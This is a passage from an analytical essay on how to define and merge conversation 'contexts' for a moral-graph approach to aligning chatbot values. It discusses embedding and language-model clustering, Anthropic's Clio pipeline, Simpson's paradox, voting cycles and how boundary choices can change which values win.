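| bge-large-en-v1.5, with Attention Relay | 67.2 | 157.8 |

Attention Relay is Luo and Chatziafratis's own method and needs no extra training. A language model processes the text along with the question, and the embedding model then gives more weight to the words that the language model attended to.

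They also found that the embeddings often contained the missing information. A simple classifier could identify an article's country from the ordinary embeddings with 94% to 96% accuracy, even though the embeddings didn't cluster by country. So an ordinary embedding of the girl's message may well contain the information that she faces a conflict of conscience, even if her message is grouped by the topic of abortion.

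These results are encouraging, but neither study used moral dilemmas, and it is harder to tell from a text what kind of choice someone faces than which country is involved. For four of the five embedding models that Luo and Chatziafratis examined, Attention Relay improved grouping by location two to six times as much when an article named the country as when it only implied it. This difference matters for value judgments because people in distress often don't say so. A designer could test whether an instruction to group by the kind of choice separates pairs like the two messages about heart pills.

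### Clustering values is a different task

If topic gets in the way, a designer might cluster the values instead of the situations. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) did this for *VAL-BENCH*, a benchmark that tests whether models keep the same position when a question favours one side of a controversy or the other. They used language models to extract more than 34,000 values from 22,950 prompts, embedded the values, and reduced them to 1,000 with k-means. The task resembles merging duplicate values cards in the moral graph, where the aim is to stop counting one value under several names.

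The resulting groups would make poor contexts. "Transparency" applies both to an index that rates fashion companies and to failures to investigate sexual abuse. "Pragmatism over principle" applies to animal testing for cosmetics and to the politics of Julius Caesar. Someone could reasonably think transparency is the wisest value in an abuse inquiry but a minor one in fashion, yet they would have only one vote if both were treated as the same context.

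A single controversy also produces conflicting values. The prompts about sweatshops yielded workers' rights and inequality minimization on one side, and utilitarianism and labor devaluation on the other. Conflicting values should be in separate clusters but share a context, because participants can only say which value is wiser if both apply to the same situation. "Prioritizing accountability" and "evading accountability" are both among the ten most common values in VAL-Bench, and a program that merged them because of their similar wording would erase a disagreement that participants are supposed to settle by voting.

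Gupta and colleagues separately sorted the controversies into 20 categories with the help of a language model. These categories are topics, such as politics, religion and sports ethics, so they would not work as contexts either. The religion category, for example, includes both child sexual abuse in the Church and the ordination of women as rabbis.

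## Merging and assigning contexts with a language model

A language model can read two messages and judge whether their writers face the same kind of choice, even if the messages share few words. This takes much longer than comparing embeddings, so systems often use embeddings to find candidates and a language model to decide between them. Moral Graph Elicitation merged duplicate values cards this way, and a designer can adapt the method to contexts.

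### How the trial merged values cards

Two people with the same value will rarely describe it in the same words. If both of their cards stay in the graph, the votes for that value are split. To prevent this, Klingefjord and colleagues kept a pool of canonical cards, which started empty. Whenever an interview produced a new card, a program searched the pool for cards with similar embeddings. It embedded only the attentional policies, so two cards couldn't match just because both had "honesty" in the title. A language model then checked whether the new card and a candidate met all four of these criteria:

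- Someone told to follow the policies on one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
- A participant who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind the cards would see any difference in the policies as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

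If the model found a match, the participant saw the canonical card and said how well it represented them. If not, the new card joined the pool. Only canonical cards went on to the stories and votes.

When asked afterwards, 95% of participants felt their merged card represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues think they could reach 99%, for example by using this approval data to adjust the embeddings. The 95% figure is good evidence that the method rarely merged cards people wanted to keep apart. It gives little information about duplicates the method missed, because two people with separate cards for the same value would each be satisfied with their own.

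### Adapting the criteria to contexts

The table adapts the four criteria to contexts. The adaptation is new, and nobody has tested it.

| Criterion for cards | Version for contexts | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same things to attend to | Someone reading one description would pick out exactly the same scenarios as someone reading the other | Readers may agree on every scenario the designer tries and disagree about the next one |
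| Each person would accept the other card | Participants would vote the same way under either description | The votes may match for different reasons |
| Same level of detail | Neither description is much broader than the other | A model may mistake a short description for a broad one |
| Differences are oversights | Participants would accept one rewritten description in place of both | A detail that one person overlooked may be the whole point for another |

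The first two criteria can conflict. "When someone asks about assisted dying" and "When someone asks about assisted suicide" cover the same scenarios, but the second wording may turn some voters against the person asking. Keeping both contexts would be a mistake, since a new message would belong equally to both. It would be better to write one neutral description and collect new votes.

If only the third criterion fails, the narrower context can go under the broader one. For example, the designer may want to record that "When advising someone about a relationship" contains "When someone's partner has threatened them", even though the two are not duplicates.

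The second criterion is the hardest for a model to apply, because the model has to predict how people would vote. In the trial, participants could correct a bad merge by saying that the card didn't represent them. A context written by a model doesn't represent a particular participant who could correct it, so the designer would have to show both descriptions to some participants and compare their votes.

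### Why the embedding search comes first

A set of n prompts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For 10,000 prompts, that is 49,995,000 pairs, and a model that judged one pair per second would need about 19 months. Comparing each prompt only with its 20 nearest neighbours would take at most 200,000 judgments, or just over two days. The actual number is lower because two prompts that are among each other's nearest neighbours need only one comparison.

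The drawback is that the model never compares the pairs that the search leaves out, which may include the Christian girl's message and the one from the soldier with religious doubts. The designer can estimate how many matches the search misses by having the model compare a random sample of prompts with every context. With 50 prompts and 300 contexts, this takes only 15,000 judgments.

*Evalet* (2025), a system for examining language model outputs, clusters items by their embeddings, then merges duplicate groups and reassigns items. These later steps can fix some mistakes from an initial search.

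### Clio, a complete pipeline

The AI company Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having employees read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model answers a question about each conversation, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out private details. Anthropic calls the feature that the question asks about a *facet*.
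2. An embedding model converts each answer into 768 numbers.
3. K-means groups the answers.
4. A larger model names and describes each group. It reads 50 random answers from the group and the 50 closest answers outside it.
5. The larger model arranges the groups into a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for about 40 neighbouring groups at a time, removes duplicate categories, and assigns each group to the one that fits best. It then renames the categories to match what they contain, and repeats the process until there are few enough at the top.

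Step 4 is especially useful for writing context descriptions. A model that reads only messages from bereaved people might call the group "When someone is upset". If it also reads nearby messages from students nervous about exams, it is more likely to mention bereavement, which distinguishes the two groups.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at the time, so a designer could afford to run the pipeline several times with different questions. They also tried HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering for the hierarchy, but found that the language model gave better results.

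If types of conversation form a continuum, with no clear gaps between groups, then many of the boundaries in Clio are just where k-means happened to divide it. These boundaries do little harm to an analyst who is browsing the groups, but in a moral graph they would determine whose votes are counted together.

#### The question decides what counts as similar

Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question in step 1 controls which conversations end up close together. Asking about the topic produces different groups from asking about the user's style of prompting. For the earlier messages about a mother's heart pills, a model might give these invented answers:

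| Question | The mother forgets her pills | The mother refuses her pills |
|---|---|---|
| What is the user asking for? | Help getting their mother to take her heart pills | Help getting their mother to take her heart pills |
| What kind of choice does the user face? | How to help someone do what she already wants to do | Whether to put pressure on someone who has made up her mind |

The answers to the first question are identical, so no clustering method can separate the two messages afterwards, but those to the second have little in common.

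A facet can also ignore topic. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to sort 249,834 conversations by how serious a mistake would be. A model rated each conversation on whether the result could be undone, who else would see it, and how much harm an error could cause. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, at only about 24%, so topic would have been a poor guide to the stakes. A designer of contexts could use a similar facet alongside the kind of choice, to avoid losing facts such as the Christian girl's deadline.

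#### How accurate is it?

Tamkin and colleagues checked each step by hand and also tested the pipeline on conversations that Claude had written from known topics.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accurate summaries, out of 200 conversations | 96% |
| Accurate titles, out of 183 groups | 97% |
| Conversations that did not clearly belong in their group | about 3% |
| Accurate titles for broader categories | 97% |
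| Correct category, 19,476 ordinary synthetic conversations | 94% |
| Correct category, 19,488 synthetic conversations on harmful topics | 84% |

These are strong results for sorting conversations by topic. But in the tests on synthetic conversations, Clio received the correct broad categories and only had to assign its groups to them. When it created the categories itself, most were sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions in a category that also covered technology troubleshooting. None of the tests measured whether Clio can group people who need the same kind of advice.

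Context strings could contain the same kinds of mistakes as the summaries. The summary mistakes occurred mainly in long conversations about several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests and tended to focus on the more harmful ones.

To protect privacy, Clio removes groups with too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives the example of removing groups with fewer than 50 chats. So anyone who used Clio to find contexts would need another way to find rare situations.

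### Telling the model what the groups are for

The designer can also state a goal for the clustering. In *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) gave a language model some of the texts and a goal, such as grouping comments on computer-written summaries by what the commenter thought was wrong. The model proposed possible groups, each with a written explanation, and then judged which texts fitted each explanation. An optimisation program then chose the set of groups that covered most of the texts with the least overlap. For contexts, it would be better to drop the penalty for overlap, since one message can properly belong to several contexts.

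Later work has found that this kind of guidance helps. *ClusterFusion* (2025) combines embeddings with a language model, and adding domain knowledge and the user's preferences to the prompt raised its accuracy on a specialised dataset from 53.8 to 66.0. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) splits the work between several language-model agents, and lets a user describe in ordinary words what to group by and give a target range for the number of groups. On seven public benchmarks, its average adjusted Rand index was 47% higher than that of the strongest earlier method. This index measures how often two groupings agree about whether a pair of items belongs together, adjusted so that 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement by chance. The 47% is a relative improvement, so it could mean going from 0.40 to 0.59, which would still leave many pairs wrongly grouped or separated.

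For a small set, a model can do all the grouping without embeddings. *A Hybrid Supervised-LLM Pipeline for Actionable Suggestion Mining in Unstructured Customer Reviews* (2026) first sorts suggestions into categories such as food quality, then has a model check whether pairs share a theme. The model then reads all the suggestions in a category together, proposes themes and assigns the suggestions to them. It leaves a suggestion on its own if no theme fits. This only works if the whole category fits in the model's input, but it lets the model consider every item before it separates the themes.

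Models that label each text separately produce far too many labels. In *Traceable by Design* (2026), a model labelling the paragraphs of responses to an EU consultation produced 1,458 different topic labels, which later processing reduced to 224. The near-duplicates included "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". These labels probably refer to similar events, but "censorship" is a much stronger accusation than "pressure". A program that merges them and keeps the most common label may put a verdict into the description without anyone deciding to. The paper recommends reviewing rare labels manually and setting a new similarity threshold for each dataset.

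A good grouping also needs descriptions that a model can use to place new messages. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) tested this for 64 clusters of text. A model gave each cluster a title, a description, and criteria for what to include and exclude. A model then used these to classify new texts and chose the right cluster 56% of the time. That is far better than the 1.6% expected by chance, but too inaccurate for a chatbot that gives advice. Moral contexts may be easier or harder to tell apart than these clusters, so designers should run the same test on their own descriptions before using them in conversations.

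### Assigning a context during a conversation

Once the contexts are in place, the chatbot has to decide which of them applies each time it replies. With a shortlist added, the method that Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated in the Ritalin conversation would find the context in three steps:

1. A model reads the conversation so far and writes one or more context strings.
2. An embedding search finds the most similar stored contexts.
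3. A model reads this shortlist and decides which contexts apply, if any.

The chatbot then uses the winning card for each context in its reply, and the process starts again when the user responds.

In an invented continuation of the Christian girl's conversation, she begins by asking for advice and then becomes distressed. The card "Steady Presence", also invented, directs attention to whether the person is safe and to one small thing they could do next.

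| Turn | What she writes | Generated string | Stored context | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She asks what she should do, as a Christian who is considering an abortion | When someone's faith makes a decision harder | When advising someone who must soon decide whether to act against their convictions | "Faith-anchored personal growth" |
| 2 | She has an appointment on Friday and asks what would happen if she waited | When someone needs medical facts before a deadline | When explaining medical options to someone with little time | "Medical Clarity" |
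| 3 | She is shaking, can't stop crying, and has nobody to talk to | When someone panics about a decision | When advising someone in distress | "Steady Presence" |

Suppose the string generated on the third turn has a similarity of 0.83 to the context about convictions and 0.79 to the one about distress, because "decision" and "decide" are close. A program that relied only on embeddings would keep discussing her faith, whereas a language model given both descriptions should identify her panic as more important at this moment.

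The result depends heavily on how much of the conversation the model uses in step 1. If it uses only the third message, it will miss the appointment on Friday. If it summarises the whole conversation, two turns about the pregnancy may outweigh one about panic. The designer could ask for two kinds of string, one about what the user needs now and one about earlier facts that still matter. The chatbot could then calm her down first and still take the appointment into account.

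*LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) offers some evidence that models can extract more than one concern from a conversation. A model divided customer-support chats into segments and listed the customer's concerns in each. Its F1 score against experts' labels for 150 segments was 0.84, where 1 would mean it found every concern and added no false ones. Customers usually say what is wrong, though, so a model may do less well with people in distress, who often don't.

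Even if a language model picks the right context for 95% of turns, it will make at least one mistake in 26% of six-turn conversations and 46% of twelve-turn ones, assuming its errors are independent. Shao and colleagues found that conversations with the lowest stakes averaged 6.5 turns and those with the highest averaged 12.4. The model therefore has more chances to make a mistake in the conversations where one could do the most harm.

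Treating a calm person as distressed is annoying, but missing real distress can be dangerous. So it makes sense for the chatbot to switch to the distress context on fairly weak evidence and to require stronger evidence before switching back. Otherwise, a single "ok, thanks" could send it straight back to explaining medical options.

### Several matches, or none

The girl could also ask for medical facts and panic in the same message, and then two contexts apply at once.

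The chatbot can often use both cards by responding to the panic in its first few sentences and then briefly answering the medical question. If the cards recommend incompatible replies, the graph can't show which one should take priority, because each of its edges compares two values within one context. The designer could set a priority in advance, such as safety before information, but participants haven't voted on that value judgment. If the combination is common, it would be better to create a context for it, such as "When someone in distress needs urgent facts", and collect votes.

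The model needs the option to answer that no stored context fits. Clio's prompt for building its hierarchy requires the model to assign every group to the best available category. This is reasonable for mapping how people use Claude, but risky for choosing the advice a chatbot will follow. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to pretend to be her dead mother. The closest stored context might be "When comforting someone who is grieving", with a winning card about warmth and patience. The chatbot could follow that card and play the mother very well, even though none of the voters had considered whether it should.

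Step 3 should therefore always include "none of these" as an option. The chatbot can then use a broader context or, if none fits, its general instructions. The program should record the message so that the designer can collect votes on it later. WiseLLama, the Meaning Alignment Institute's small model, doesn't need this option because it writes its own choice type as it answers, but its tags don't show whether a situation is unfamiliar.

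### Four sources of error and how to reduce them

#### Order

Klingefjord and colleagues built their pool one card at a time, so the result could depend on who took part first. The same could happen with these three invented contexts:

- A: "When comforting someone who is grieving"
- B: "When helping someone after a death in the family"
- C: "When helping someone settle a dead relative's affairs"

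Suppose a model labels A and B as duplicates, and B and C as duplicates, but not A and C. If B arrives first, A and C both merge into it, leaving one context. If the order is A, B, C, then B merges into A, and C becomes a second context. If the order is C, B, A, then B merges into C, and A becomes the second context. People who need help with a will might get advice about grief just because of the order in which the program processed the descriptions.

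To reduce the effect of merge order, the designer can run the merging in several random orders, accept the merges that occur in nearly all of them, and have people decide the rest. Order can also matter within a single prompt. Clio shuffles the list of categories before asking the model to choose one, so that no category benefits from always being near the top.

#### Inconsistent answers

A language model may label contexts A and B as the same when A comes first in the prompt, but as different when B comes first. One of the two answers must be wrong, because the order doesn't affect whether the contexts are the same. The designer can ask in both orders and merge the contexts only if the model labels them the same both times.

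The model's answers about the three contexts above may each be reasonable, because helping after a death includes both comfort and paperwork. The designer should repeat the questions to check whether the answers are stable. If they change, showing the model all three descriptions together may produce a more consistent grouping. If the answers stay the same, the contexts probably overlap, and it may be better to split B than to merge it with either of the others.

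#### Wording of the question

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups, including Shao and colleagues, write their own questions for Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights). Anthropic's *enabling independent research* (2026) reports that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

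Shao and colleagues illustrate how much the wording of prompts can matter. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with a model's. The labels matched only 56% of the time at first, but matched every time after the researchers revised the prompts. The improvement is encouraging, but the final score is weak evidence of accuracy because the researchers used the same conversations to revise and test the prompts. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right about 11% of the time.

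The designer should set aside some conversations for a final test, taken from the chatbot's real users if privacy rules allow it. It is also worth writing three versions of the prompt that checks whether two messages share a context. If two messages share a context under only one version, the designer shouldn't pool their votes until somebody has read both messages.

#### The model's own moral assumptions

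A model that merges contexts makes the same kind of value judgments as a designer who draws them by hand. If it treats religion as irrelevant to medical advice, for example, it will merge the Christian girl's question with one from a woman with no religion. Klingefjord and colleagues discuss model bias only in connection with the stories, but it could also affect how a model merges cards, since the model has to predict which differences people would regard as oversights.

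The instructions in a prompt also introduce assumptions. Clio's prompts tell the model to assume neither good nor bad faith, but also to slightly prefer categories that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This preference helps detect abuse, which is one of Clio's purposes. In a system for eliciting values, it might lead the model to label a group of questions about leaving a religion "When someone wants to deceive their family".

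Using models from several developers can expose some of these assumptions, although the models may share others because they learned from similar text. A more direct test is to ask one model to judge the same pair from different moral positions. It could judge whether a devout Christian would consider the two abortion questions the same kind of choice, and whether someone who thinks faith should play no part in medical advice would. If the answers differ, where to draw the boundary is itself a moral question, and participants should decide it before anyone pools their votes.

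## How boundaries change which values win

Merging two contexts can reverse a result even if no votes change. In this example, which uses invented cards and counts, participants see one card at a time and say whether they would endorse it in a given context.

| Card | Motivating a reluctant child | Advising someone in distress | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient Listening" | 9 of 10 (90%) | 30 of 90 (33%) | 39 of 100 (39%) |
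| "Practical Next Steps" | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

"Patient Listening" leads in both contexts, yet "Practical Next Steps" wins easily in the pooled count. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

It happens because the cards had unequal exposure. Participants were much harder to please about distress, and "Patient Listening" had 90% of its showings there. "Practical Next Steps" had 90% of its showings in the context where people endorsed nearly everything. The pooled rate is an average of the two contexts, weighted by exposure:

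- "Patient Listening": 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 33% = 39%
- "Practical Next Steps": 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

If each card had half its showings in each context, "Patient Listening" would lead by 62% to 50%. It would also lead with any other mix that both cards shared. More votes don't help if the cards' mixes still differ, because multiplying every count by a hundred leaves the percentages unchanged.

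Unequal exposure could realistically distort rankings. Participants in the moral graph trial's transfer test saw cards chosen partly for their similarity to each participant's own value. If a designer pooled votes per showing across scenarios, a card could rank highly because of where it appeared and who saw it.

Separating contexts can also mislead. Suppose a designer sorts conversations by whether the user is still upset at the end. If a chatbot following one value calms most users, only the hardest cases remain in its "still upset" group, so that value may look worse there than one that calms hardly anyone. Contexts for comparing values should depend on facts that were already true before the chatbot replied.

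### Adjusting moral weights by context

The best-known example of Simpson's paradox comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men had a higher admission rate overall, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Among the six largest departments, women had the higher rate in four. Szabo and Modgil (2025) use this case in *Accounting for Context* to explain a similar reversal among moral theories, though they overstate the Berkeley result by writing that women did better in every department.

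Szabo and Modgil start from a common way to combine moral theories, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each theory t gives an action x a score, t(x), for how good a choice it is. Each theory also has a credence, c(t), which they treat as the share of people who support it. An action's combined score is the average of the theories' scores, weighted by credence, and the action with the highest score wins.

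People usually give their moral judgments in simplified scenarios, so Szabo and Modgil adjust the credences to the actual situation. Theories that depend on predicting consequences should count for less when predictions are unreliable, and theories that follow fixed rules should count for less in situations the rules didn't foresee. Each such consideration is a number g(x, t) between 0 and 1, and one of their two adjustments multiplies the credence by all of them:

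c_x(t) = α · g₁(x, t) · … · g_m(x, t) · c(t)

Here α rescales the credences so that they add up to 1. The other adjustment uses the smallest of the numbers, including c(t), instead of their product. With either adjustment, a theory's weight can differ between actions.

In one worked example, a small robot can fight only one of two fires in a hospital. The left room holds insulin, which is scarce because the country is under blockade, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, the view that each action should be judged by its consequences, has a credence of 0.6. Two-level utilitarianism, the view that one should follow rules where they exist and calculate consequences where they don't, has a credence of 0.4. Its rule about saving lives covers the patient, but it has no rule that covers the insulin.

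The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence by 0.1 wherever a theory relies on calculation. The rule about the patient needs no calculation, so its multiplier is 1. For the left room, both credences shrink by the same factor, and rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, they become 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling.

| | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
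|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Combined score | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes to the right one. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to put one action above another whenever every theory does.

The violation comes from the rule for combining theories, used together with either adjustment. Neither form of utilitarianism violates the principle, and neither does deontology, the family of theories based on duties and prohibitions. Szabo and Modgil also give an example with utilitarianism and deontology, but the principle doesn't apply to it because those two theories disagree about which room to save.

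They prove a more general result. Suppose all the theories prefer one action, but some theory scores the rejected action higher than a different theory scores the preferred one. Then some set of contextual adjustments will make the rejected action win. The example meets this condition because two-level utilitarianism gives the right room 3, while act utilitarianism gives the left room only 1.

Szabo and Modgil think this is acceptable because the context should affect how much each theory counts, but their example supports this view only weakly. The calculations about the left room are unreliable under both theories, but rescaling cancels the penalty for this. The right room wins because most of its weight falls on the theory that gives higher scores to everything. If act utilitarianism gave both rooms 4 more points, it would still score the left room one point higher, but the combined scores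 would be 4.6 and 3.13, and the left room would win. With the same weights for both rooms, adding those points could not change the winner.

A designer who weights participants' votes could make the same mistake. If doctors' votes count more on one card and parents' votes count more on another, both groups could prefer the first card while the second gets the higher weighted total. Using the same weights for every card in a comparison prevents this.

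Szabo and Modgil are more persuasive about how much simplified scenarios leave out. In one of their examples, people judge that a self-driving car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. In a wider tunnel, the car could instead slide along the wall and risk injuring the passenger and one pedestrian. The case for sacrificing the passenger is then weaker, although the people involved are the same. So whether two situations count as the same context can depend partly on the options available.

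### Merging contexts in a moral graph

Votes on the edges of a moral graph are less exposed to Simpson's paradox, because each voter compares two values directly. If most people prefer A to B in each of two contexts, most of the pooled votes also prefer A to B. Merging causes a different problem when there are three values. Take these invented results, which use the earlier cards about parenting:

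| Context | Wiser value | Less wise value |
|---|---|---|
| A child is bored by homework | "Igniting Curiosity" | "Inspiring Discipline" |
| A child has put off a school project all summer | "Inspiring Discipline" | "Protecting Rest" |
| A child is grieving | "Protecting Rest" | "Igniting Curiosity" |

Kept apart, each context has a clear winner. PageRank can be pictured as a reader who follows an edge 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a value at random. The winning value has no outgoing edge, so from there the reader always jumps at random. If the losing value's score is l, the winner's is 1 − l, and

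l = 0.15/2 + 0.85(1 − l)/2

This gives l ≈ 0.35, so the winner scores about 0.65 in every context.

In a merged graph, the three edges form a cycle. Each value has one incoming and one outgoing edge, so each scores a third. The values tie even though each judgment was clear and the same people could have agreed with all three.

Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle in their graph and ignored its edges when they calculated the winners. They expect cycles to reveal questions that are really about power, where one side wins only if another loses, and suggest handling these with separate personalised models or a vote. That would be the wrong response to the parenting cycle, because restoring its three contexts is enough to remove the cycle.

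A cycle can also arise within one context, from real disagreement. Suppose three equal groups of parents consider the same bored child. The first group ranks curiosity first, then discipline, then rest. The second ranks discipline first, then rest, then curiosity. The third ranks rest first, then curiosity, then discipline. Two-thirds of the parents then prefer curiosity to discipline, two-thirds prefer discipline to rest, and two-thirds prefer rest to curiosity. This is called Condorcet's paradox. The designer should check whether all of a cycle's edges belong to the same context before deciding what the cycle means.

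A cycle at least shows that something needs attention. If nobody had asked about the summer project, the merged graph would contain only two edges, from discipline to curiosity and from curiosity to rest. PageRank would then give rest 0.47, curiosity 0.34 and discipline 0.18. Rest would win for every child, including the bored one, although nobody compared it with anything in that context. With no cycle, the graph would give no sign that a parent whose son finds homework dull was getting advice meant for a grieving child.

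### Are many value conflicts illusory?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many value conflicts are illusory, and that this partly explains how people could agree on a graph about abortion. They think these apparent conflicts arise mainly because one side has offered a slogan, and the value behind it may not conflict with anything. Another reason is that the two values apply in different contexts. When a conflict is real, they look for a third value that both sides consider wiser. If they find none, they make no recommendation, which happened about 4% of the time.

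The 4% figure is weaker support than it sounds because the method avoids many conflicts before anyone votes. GPT-4 paired only values that it could present as more and less wise versions of each other, so opposing values were less likely to reach a vote. Klingefjord and colleagues also don't report how many conflicts disappeared because of context, so the trial can't show how common these are.

The claim is true of some conflicts, such as when one parent defends discipline while thinking about road safety and another defends curiosity while thinking about homework.

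Splitting contexts finely enough removes any conflict. If every edge has its own context, no two edges can disagree and no cycle can form. A designer could separate messages sent before noon from those sent after, or give each participant a private context, and report complete agreement, but the resulting graph would provide no information about the next message.

Splitting one context into two needs a reason that is independent of the disagreement the split removes. Broome's rule for splitting outcomes requires a reason, but people can dispute what counts as one. A reason would be more convincing if people on both sides accepted the difference between the contexts as relevant before they knew how it would affect the result. It would be even more convincing if the same difference also explained votes on other pairs of values.

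The designer can also ask the same people to vote in both proposed contexts. Suppose 100 people choose between "Medical Clarity" and "Faith-anchored personal growth" for two versions of the Christian girl's message, one where she must decide this week and one where she has several weeks. The table shows two invented voting patterns, with votes for "Medical Clarity" listed first.

| Pattern | Must decide this week | Several weeks left | Pooled |
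|---|---|---|---|
| Most people change their vote | 80 to 20 | 20 to 80 | 100 to 100 |
| Nobody changes their vote | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 100 to 100 |

The pooled votes are tied in both patterns. In the top row, people agree once they know how much time she has, so the conflict was mostly illusory. In the bottom row, the deadline makes no difference, so the disagreement is real.

Having the same people vote twice helps separate the effect of the situation from the effect of who voted. In the trial, each participant chose one of the three scenarios, so any difference in results could reflect who chose each one. If religious participants mostly chose the abortion question and others mostly chose the homework question, faith might win in the first and lose in the second even if nobody thought the situation mattered.

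Some conflicts remain after a context is split because people care about what happens in the other context. The participant who accepted "Religious Adherence" only for Christians also objected to ChatGPT encouraging other faiths in other people's conversations. A rule of mutual tolerance would satisfy many people, but it is itself a value, and she rejects it. If a designer splits the context anyway, the graph will contain no conflict between her and a Muslim participant, although she still objects to ChatGPT encouraging Islam.

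Other participants may reasonably outvote her, but the designer should record that she lost rather than report that the disagreement was never real.

### The power to draw the lines

Geographers have studied the same problem with maps. They often compare places by adding up data for areas such as counties or districts, and the results depend on where the borders run. They call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Results can change when the areas become larger or smaller (the scale effect), or when the number of areas stays the same but the borders move (the zoning effect).

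Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor measured how large the effect can be in "A Million or So Correlation Coefficients" (1979). They combined Iowa's 99 counties into larger areas in many ways and calculated the correlation between the share of older residents and the share of Republican voters for each grouping. The correlation ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, even though the people and their votes were the same every time.

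Both effects can occur with contexts. In this invented example, ten people vote between values A and B in each of nine situations. A gets 7 votes in each of situations 1 to 4, 2 in each of situations 5 and 6, 1 in each of situations 7 and 8, and none in situation 9. Overall, A has 34 of the 90 votes.

| Contexts | Situations grouped together | Situations where A guides the reply |
|---|---|---|
| One | All nine | 0 |
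| Nine | None | 4 |
| Three | 1, 2, 5; 3, 4, 6; 7, 8, 9 | 6 |
| Three | 1, 2, 9; 3, 5, 6; 4, 7, 8 | 0 |

When the number of contexts rises from one to nine, A goes from guiding no replies to guiding four, which is a scale effect. The two sets of three contexts differ only in zoning. In the first set, A wins two contexts by 16 votes to 14 and loses the third by 2 to 28. Someone who wants A to win would draw the boundaries this way, giving A just enough supporters to win two contexts, as a politician might when drawing electoral districts. In the second set, A's supporters are spread too thinly to win any context.

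Whoever draws the contexts therefore has considerable power over the result without changing any votes. In some ways this is more power than drawing electoral districts gives. Districts usually have to be connected pieces of land, and voters can see a strange shape on a map. A context can include any situations that fit a description, and a language model can write a reasonable-sounding description for almost any three situations. It is also easy to use this power by accident. Someone who thinks faith is a private matter may never consider separating contexts by religion, and will sincerely believe that the votes alone decided the result.

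The designer has little room to change the winner by moving boundaries when support is lopsided. If A had at least 6 of 10 votes in every situation, it would win under any grouping. Boundaries matter most when support varies widely between situations, as it does in the averaging problem with broad contexts. A designer who can predict the votes can choose boundaries that favour one side, even if the boundaries are fixed before the vote.

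### How Claude's values vary with the task

Real conversations offer some evidence of how much values depend on context. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines the values that Anthropic's chatbot Claude expressed in a week of conversations in February 2025, using the same privacy-preserving approach as Clio. Nobody voted on whether Claude should have expressed those values.

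"Values in the Wild" started with 700,000 conversations and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments. A language model listed the values in each conversation, naming each in one to four words, and another identified the user's task. A value was any normative consideration that seemed to shape a reply. Human reviewers judged that 98.8% of the extracted values matched the conversation. The researchers sorted the 3,307 different values they found into 266 groups, then 26, then five broad domains: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

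A few values appeared in nearly every context. Claude expressed helpfulness in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Three-quarters of the values appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Many rarer values were tied to a particular task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics.

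Broad contexts may be enough for values such as clarity, while others need narrower ones. But some of the dependence on task comes from the labels. The list includes "patient autonomy", "learner autonomy" and "team autonomy", which all include their setting in the label. If the researchers had merged them into "autonomy", it would have appeared in healthcare, education and the workplace, and looked much less dependent on context. It is also unsurprising that historical accuracy comes up when people discuss history. The finding about healthy boundaries is more informative, because Claude could have emphasized loyalty or forgiveness when asked about a difficult partner.

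The measure of association depends on the categories too. Huang and colleagues compared how often a value occurred in a task, O, with how often it would occur if values and tasks were unrelated, E. They then calculated an adjusted residual:

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p_v)(1 − p_t))

where p_v and p_t are the value's and the task's shares of the total. For historical accuracy and controversial events, r was 24.55. For creative collaboration and writing science fiction it was 20.73, which they interpret as a weaker association.

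However, r also grows with the number of conversations. Suppose a value occurs in 1% of all conversations and 3% of those about some task. If the task has 10,000 conversations, O is 300, E is 100 and r is about 20. If the task has only 2,500, r is about 10, although the value is still three times as common as usual. Merging several small tasks that show the same pattern makes the association look stronger. Residuals are therefore a poor way to rank associations by strength, though they are good evidence that an association exists.

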